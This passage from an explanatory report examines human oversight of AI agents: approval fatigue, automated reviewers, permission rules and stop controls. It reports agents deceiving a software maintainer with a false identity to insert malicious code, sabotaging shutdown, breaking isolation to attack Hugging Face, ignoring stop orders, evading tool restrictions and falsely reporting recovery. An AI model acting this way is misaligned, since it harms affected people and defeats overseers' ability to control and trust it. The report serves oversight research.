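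The report draws on Johann Laux's proposal for institutionalised distrust, which assumes that overseers may be biased or self-interested and includes safeguards against this. Overseers would serve limited terms or rotate, several people would share decisions, and organisations would have to publish tests of how well their oversight performs. The EDPS concedes that even these safeguards may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased, as the experiments with recruiters and lenders suggest.

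Green and the EDPS disagree less than they first appear to. The EDPS also warns that relying on humans as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems, recommends public review before deployment, and says that some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, shouldn't be used at all. Most of the EDPS report's measures are sensible proposals with limited evidence behind them. The remaining difference is that Green would want an agency to show that they work before it uses the system on anyone. He seems right when someone could lose their home because of a mistake, but for a system that sorts incoming post, the trial could cost more than the errors.

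Cigna's nerve test suggests that proper review isn't always too expensive. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, two minutes with each file would have cost about $7, against an expected saving of $135. Two minutes may not be enough to catch a refusal like van Terheyden's, but the company could have tested this with seeded errors before it refused the first claim.

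## Approving an AI agent's actions

So far, the caseworker has mostly judged finished decisions. Suppose the office now asks an AI agent to find claimants whose income has changed and update their claims. When it reaches the woman with the namesake, the agent will look up the payroll record, amend her claim, stop her payment, send her a letter and close the file. Before the agent starts, the office can restrict what it may do. The caseworker can approve or change its plan, answer approval prompts (requests to allow or refuse an action before it runs), and review the work afterwards.

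### What developers do at each point

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025 about how they oversee agents that write code. Twelve used such agents every day.

Some of the developers put a lot of work into the agent's settings before a task. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of background instructions about the project. Others left the default settings alone, and several felt they had little control over the agent anyway. The welfare office could similarly give its agent an account that can read payroll records but can't stop payments. That would protect the claimant even if nobody was watching the agent, but someone else would have to stop the payments that should end.

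The developers then worked out a plan with the agent, because changing a design is easier than changing finished code. They also split large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. They found it hard to know how much detail the agent needed, since it could fill any gap with a bad guess. A detailed plan might expose the namesake problem before it affected anyone. If one step is "match payroll records to claimants by name", the caseworker can tell the agent to compare dates of birth as well, which prevents the error in every claim. If the plan leaves out "by name", he has to think to ask how the agent will match the records.

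Most developers didn't watch the agent work, though they might glance at its log or suspect a problem if it took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that close monitoring seemed unnecessary for small tasks because the agent finished them quickly.

The developers talked most about reviewing the work afterwards. One, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent work freely on a prototype. The developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own. Whenever they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

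### Shortcuts in the final review

Many of the developers therefore checked something easier than the code. Some read the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, because the code worked and every line looked legitimate. Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed.

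The caseworker could take any of these shortcuts and still miss the namesake. The plan may list an identity check even though the agent never opened the claimant's identity document. Code can pass its tests and still be defective, as in Dissanayake's study. Two agents can agree because both read the same wrong record.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can fully check. That justifies some shortcuts, but they aren't all equally safe. One developer argued that people who take full responsibility for the tests no longer need to look at the code. This is more defensible than trusting tests the agent wrote for itself, but whoever writes the tests then has to think of everything that could go wrong.

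The interviews don't show how many errors the developers missed because of these shortcuts. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, and most of the group had plenty of computing power and good tools. People with fewer resources may well check less.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Prompts during the run are meant to catch what the plan didn't reveal. They can fail because people pay less attention after repeated prompts, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of plans.

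Most of the actions are probably safe, so the 97% doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading. People may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. For a more direct test, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

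The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may reflect differences between testers, since someone who approves everything quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. The 17% is more striking because most people missed the command even before they had much reason to be tired. They were working in a test environment with no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

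Many users turn approval prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still supervising, but in a different way. They may be, but the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, and about a third of the interruptions were to add missing technical information or corrections.

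### When a prompt hides the effect

Even an alert user can't judge an action if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. "YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking.

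They found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision (some reports involved both). For example, an agent might ask permission to run a routine command that builds a program. If one of the program's components is malicious, the command can also read the user's private login key, but the prompt shows only the command.

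In Sterz's terms, a tired user lacks self-control, while a user who sees only an obscure command lacks epistemic access. Sending fewer prompts may help the tired user, but it doesn't help the other user understand the command.

In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the damage, the harm was at least partly irreversible. Written instructions weren't a reliable safeguard, since agents ignored them in 38 reports. In 77 reports, the agent could get around a restriction on its built-in file tools by running an equivalent command.

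These reports can't show how common such damage is, because people are much more likely to write about an agent that wiped a drive than one that asked too many questions. They also can't show whether users who approve each action before it runs suffer less damage than those who let the agent act without approval.

### A model in which more prompts make an agent less safe

If attention is limited, a prompt about a harmless action uses up some that a dangerous one might need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action is:

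r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of prompts the person has seen so far, and C is how many they can handle before fatigue sets in. If C is 25, the person catches every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, after labelling 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. A dangerous action can get through if the guard or the tired reviewer allows it.

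| Prompts before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, escalating about two-thirds of the actions is safer than escalating everything in all three cases, but only if the guard is good at telling which actions are harmless. Suppose C is 25 and the dangerous actions are spread evenly among the prompts. A person who sees all 125 actions will catch about 40 of the 83 dangerous ones. If a good guard escalates only 80 actions, of which 70 are dangerous, the person will catch about 45. If the guard picks 80 at random, only about 53 will be dangerous and the person will catch about 34.

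An attacker could also exploit fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan didn't test any people and says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The model assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, that fatigue depends only on the number of prompts, and that attention doesn't recover during the session. Anthropic's testers suggest that the first assumption is far too generous. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's set are dangerous, whereas dangerous actions are probably rare in ordinary work. The model gives a good reason to measure how many prompts people can handle, but an office shouldn't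 use 64% as a target.

### Three ways to give permission

An office could also try to avoid repeated prompts by having users decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two other designs in a study of 113 adults in the United States who didn't work in the software industry.

Each of them supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. In those seven, the assistant tried to call the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions and private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

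The first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

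| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group using standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions, so those that blocked more overreach weren't just refusing everything.

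The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for later. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules permitted 15. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the agent from booking the airport ride the user wanted. But every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for those actions wouldn't have blocked anything the user wanted. 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for them, though they couldn't have known this when they set the rules. Some participants also went against their earlier preferences. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the day began that the agent should never take a particular overreach action, but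 had set a rule that led to a prompt about it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

It isn't clear why this group approved so many prompts. People who wanted to refuse an action may already have chosen "never", leaving prompts they were more likely to approve. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the group also allowed more overreach in total. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions. Yan didn't ask for their reasons, and participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

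In the middle column, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who decided on each one themselves, so the result doesn't show how well a machine blocks overreach. These participants had eight fewer prompts than the first group but blocked slightly less overreach, which doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful, though eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

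The day was also a simulation that took about 11 minutes, and participants weren't risking their own money or messages. It is easier to approve $12 of insurance when an imaginary person is paying. Overreach also isn't always harmful. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, and a traveller might be glad of it. Some participants joined after Yan had stopped assigning people at random, but the results were similar without them.

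### Fewer prompts, chosen by harm and reversibility

The agent in the welfare office could ask the caseworker to approve all five of its steps, but he mainly needs to be asked about the letter and the payment. Looking up the record changes nothing, and he can reverse the amendment and reopen the file. He can't unsend the letter, though, and a restarted payment may arrive too late to cover the rent.

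Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would remove most prompts if such actions are rare. In Anthropic's data from business customers and other developers who build on its models, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 250 actions would ask about two of them on average. But Claude classified the actions, often without seeing what the customer's software did next. Some reversible actions also cause serious harm before anyone reverses them.

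Zhong and colleagues built a file system that makes more of an agent's actions reversible by holding back its changes until the user accepts them. It asks the user immediately only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because a leak can't be undone. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the damage remained in the held-back changes, which the user would have to review carefully to catch and reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the system required fewer decisions from the user, and agents succeeded as often as before.

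The office could do something similar by having the agent prepare the whole update without sending or stopping anything. The caseworker would then make one decision with the payroll record, amended claim and letter in front of him. He would be more likely to notice the date of birth this way than through five separate prompts, but every correct update would be delayed until he reviews it.

An agent can also learn when its user wants to be asked. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, 11 of whom preferred to check in at important milestones. The paper's agent asks less often about changes similar to those the user has approved before. In a small test with simulated users, it asked a cautious user about all four changes that required a check, and about two that didn't. Claude Code with written rules asked about only two of the four.

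This could go wrong if the user approved the earlier changes without reading them. The agent would mistake approval fatigue for trust and ask even less often. Fixed rules for payments and letters would prevent it from learning to skip the most important prompts.

### Prompts that state the consequences

An approval prompt can describe the effect of an action instead of the command that produces it. "Read your private login key?" is easier to judge than the name of a program that reads it. In the welfare office, "Run update 4417?" could become "Stop this claimant's housing payment from Friday, because of a second job in a payroll record with a different date of birth?" The software can mention the mismatch only if it has compared the dates of birth, so clearer wording does not replace that check.

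Yan's experiment suggests that plain language isn't enough to stop users from approving actions that go beyond their request. All three groups saw the amount, recipient or data involved in each action, and they still approved 40% to 67% of the overreach prompts. A description of the action doesn't remind users what they asked for. Adding a reminder to the prompt, such as "You asked for a ride to the airport. This would buy a lounge pass," might help, but Yan didn't test it.

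### Letting another model approve

In auto mode, a separate program checks Claude Code's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Unlike a human reviewer, the program doesn't get tired. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026 and announced the same change for most of its Claude apps in October.

The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, including all but six of those that people refused. Blocking every command that either the reviewer or a person refused would have stopped 89.6%, so this kind of human review would have added almost nothing. People might contribute more if they saw only a few difficult cases.

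But the programmer Simon Willison points out that the reviewer still missed 11%, though he agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer on attacks designed to expose its weaknesses. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Yan also cites a separate test in which automated permission systems missed some risky actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

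The study with paid testers doesn't show how often auto mode wrongly blocks safe actions. Even a low rate matters because safe actions are so common. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer catches 89% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about 11 safe actions for every dangerous one. A blocked agent usually looks for another way to continue, which can save the user a prompt but also gives the agent another chance to find a harmful action that the reviewer will allow. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

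Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who follow that advice will have more opportunities for serious harm in their manual sessions.

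These figures come from a company that sells the product, though outside firms ran some of the tests. They are strong evidence against asking people to approve hundreds of commands, but they don't show that a machine should approve the refusal of a benefit. A model that knows about computers can often recognize a dangerous command, but a model that saw only the mismatched record would have no reason to flag stopping the claimant's payment as wrong.

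### A change that a maintainer rejected

In July 2026, human approval worked against an agent that tried to obtain it by deception. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), agents went beyond the test's intended scope on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

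In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed a change to an open-source software project. The change contained hidden malicious code, which could take effect in the project only if the maintainer, who decides which contributions to accept, approved the change.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a university student warned the maintainer about the code. The agent altered the code and argued with the student, then used a second false identity to claim that it had reviewed the change and found it useful. The student didn't know he was dealing with an AI agent and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer reached the same conclusion and rejected the change. AISI found no evidence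 of real-world harm.

The maintainer could examine the code himself and compare what it did with what the contributor claimed. He also had a warning from someone with no apparent stake in the change, and the isolated run gave him evidence that didn't depend on the agent's arguments. He had the authority to refuse, and the project would stay as it was until he decided. He could check the code and refuse it without knowing who or what had written it.

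A user who sees only an agent's summary and an "approve" button has little information for judging the action. In *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, Neely (2026) argues that people who approve actions need information that doesn't come from the agent. He also reports AISI's warning that in several cases agents failed because people were vigilant, rather than because of a technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

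## Stopping an AI agent

The maintainer could take his time because the malicious code had no effect until he accepted it. An agent that is already working can do more harm the longer it takes to stop. Suppose the welfare office lets its agent update claims without asking, and it begins stopping the payments of everyone who shares a name with somebody in the payroll records. The caseworker has to notice, decide to stop the agent, and reach a control that can stop it. The control then has to work, and it has to leave the claims in a state where nobody comes to harm while the office finds out what went wrong.

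### How much happens before a halt

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the agent takes one irreversible action every two seconds. The caseworker needs 40 seconds to notice the problem and 10 to decide, and the control, which is already on his screen, takes 5 seconds to work. The agent therefore runs for another 55 seconds and finishes 27 actions. In general:

actions finished = (time to notice + decide + reach the control + enforce the halt) ÷ time per action, rounded down

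A control that worked instantly would prevent only two of the 27 actions. Noticing within 10 seconds would prevent 15. If the caseworker had to spend half a minute getting to another computer, the agent would finish 42 actions.

Some agents do damage much faster. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), a short summary of a press report, describes another that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a steady rate, it would have deleted about 26,000 in the caseworker's 55 seconds.

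Wang and colleagues analysed 695 reported incidents. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those involved agents working largely on their own. Press reports can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

People may also see a danger and not use the control. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who became trapped in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but reminding people that they are allowed to press a button takes little effort. A caseworker may need that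 reminder more than a passenger does, because the agent's mistakes look like ordinary updates and he may expect to be blamed for stopping it needlessly.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured how often people stop an agent in time, or how long each step of a halt takes. Anthropic's figures on how often users interrupt a Claude Code turn don't show whether they did so before any damage was done. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the same research, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and the longest last more than 45 minutes. If someone needed 55 seconds to halt the agent, over half of turns would end before they could do it.

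The UK AI Security Institute said it contained its agents' unsanctioned activity within roughly an hour of discovering it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). This is one of the few published figures for how long it took to stop AI agents in a real incident, and it excludes the time before anyone noticed the activity. An agent taking one action every two seconds would complete 1,800 actions in an hour.

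Perez had two language models classify incidents of AI harm from a public database. Somebody stopped the system in about 20% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, and in 32% of the 120 that involved agentic systems. These figures include stops that came long after the harm began, such as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. About two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, often from vehicles or robots, so they are weak evidence about office software. Successful early stops are also less likely to make the news.

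The office could measure how long it takes to stop the agent by running the agent on copies of closed claims and having it start making a planted error. The office would record when the caseworker noticed the error, when he used the stop control and when the agent finished its last action.

### An agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta's Superintelligence Labs on making AI follow human intentions, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on her email. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her account. She asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

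Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Yue said this process, called compaction, lost her original instruction that the agent wait for her approval but kept the task of clearing out the inbox.

Yue saw the deletions on her phone and ordered the agent to stop. According to Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*, her messages included "do not do that", "stop, don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and ended all its processes.

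Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without her approval. Wang and colleagues say it irreversibly deleted more than 200, but people can usually restore emails from the archive or the trash, so the permanent loss may have been smaller.

Compaction explains why the agent started without approval, but not why it ignored Yue's later messages. The published accounts don't settle this. The software may pass new messages to the model only between steps, so a bulk deletion already under way would continue. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports another explanation from readers, who said that OpenClaw has a built-in command consisting of the single word "stop". If they are right, Yue might have halted the agent by sending only that word, but a control that depends on exact wording is poorly suited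 to somebody in a panic.

The agent then saved a rule to its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. Compaction wouldn't erase that file, but the agent could still disregard the rule. Zhong and colleagues found both problems in their reports of file damage. In 28 cases, the agent's software had dropped an instruction from a long session, and in others the agent ignored an instruction.

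### Controls outside the model

Perez explains why a control outside the model can stop an agent more reliably than telling it to stop. A language model only produces text. To delete an email, it writes a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account carries it out. Telling the model to stop adds more text for it to process. An outside control can end the program, cancel its password or digital key, or cut its connection, whatever the model writes next.

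An office may need to take more than one step to stop an AI agent. If it ends the program but leaves the access key active, another copy of the agent can continue the work. If it cancels only the key to the payment system, the agent may go on sending letters.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends controls that an agent can't tamper with, ranging from slowing or pausing it to isolating it or shutting it down completely. A caseworker who only suspects a mistake can pause the agent without discarding its work. In the tests that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, so the tests don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

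An agent can also obey the wrong person. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop control therefore has to check who is using it. But if access is too restricted, the person who notices the problem may not be able to act. The office could let any caseworker pause the agent but allow only a few people to restart it.

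### What remains after the agent stops

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Stopping it halfway through a claim can leave the claimant with neither money nor a letter, and won't retrieve a file that the agent has already copied to another agency.

Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose software agent repeatedly sent out technicians by mistake and kept doing so while staff tried to stop it. Halting the agent couldn't bring back technicians who were already on the road. Another agent, while exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

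Stopping one agent may also leave others running. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't shut down unidentified agents on somebody else's computers.

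The office therefore needs to know which tasks the agent has scheduled, which messages are waiting to go out, which other agents it has started and which keys they hold. It shouldn't rely on the agent for this information. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11% it made false claims, in one case inventing steps for recovering the data.

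An agent may also be able to help repair damage. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compared videos of agents attempting repairs. They were told to count only what each agent had completed, ignore failed attempts and penalise actions that worked against the goal. An office could use the same standard and give no credit for an apology if the claimant's payment has not restarted.

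### Limiting the damage in advance

People can't react within nine seconds, so the most useful safeguards limit the damage an agent can do before anyone notices, though each has a drawback.

**Staged changes** wait in a holding area until someone accepts them. Zhong's file system works this way and slows file operations very little, but a person still has to review the changes, and correct changes wait along with wrong ones. The system also covers only files, so it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

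**Backups** let the office restore what an agent has destroyed, unless the agent deletes them too, as happened at PocketOS. They take up storage, and restoring last night's copy discards today's legitimate work unless the office has recorded it elsewhere.

**Rate and spending limits** restrict how much an agent can do before somebody halts it. If the office's agent could stop only one payment a minute, it would stop at most one in the 55 seconds a halt takes, instead of 27. But 600 legitimate changes would take ten hours. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A $20 spending limit would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked any larger purchase he wanted.

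**Expiring permissions** remove an agent's access after a set time or at the end of a task, so it can't use old access for something new. Somebody has to renew them, and if one expires while the agent is updating a claim, the claim can be left unfinished. They also give no protection until they expire. The PocketOS agent used a key issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete the database. A key with narrower powers would have been a better safeguard than one with an earlier expiry date.

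**Automatic pauses** remove the wait for a person to notice a problem. For example, the software could pause the agent whenever the agent stops more than ten payments in five minutes. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. With one action every two seconds, that is about seven seconds' warning, too short for the caseworker but long enough for a program. However, false alarms are a problem because a change in the benefit rules might legitimately affect hundreds of claims and trigger one pause after another, until staff restart the agent without checking.

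### When an abrupt stop is dangerous

Some systems are more dangerous if they stop suddenly. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where cutting the power can let heat and pressure build up and cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so operators have to shut the plant down in a planned order. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and cutting it after a controlled stop. An escalator's emergency stop can also injure riders, so some escalators slow down gradually when there is no emergency.

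An office agent can create a similar danger. Suppose it is moving claimants to a new payment system and cancels each old payment before setting up the new one. A halt between the two steps would leave a claimant with no housing payment. The software can prevent this by treating both steps as a single transaction, which either finishes or leaves everything as it was. If the systems can't do that, the agent could set up the new payment before cancelling the old one. A halt between the steps might then pay the claimant twice, but an overpayment is easier to correct than an eviction.

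The EU's AI Act does not define "safe state", so the office has to decide what it means for its own claims. For housing benefit, it could mean that the office keeps paying the last approved amount, holds any unsent letters and preserves the log. The office would probably overpay some people while it investigated.

The same caution would be wrong for an agent that is leaking personal data. Wang and colleagues describe a financial company whose agent exported 45,000 customer records without any approval step, and whose log recorded the export only after the data had left. In a case like that, the connection should be cut immediately, even if a task is left half finished. The office needs to decide in advance which of its agent's actions to stop at once and which to let finish. It also has to repair the name matching before anyone restarts the agent, or the same payments will stop again.
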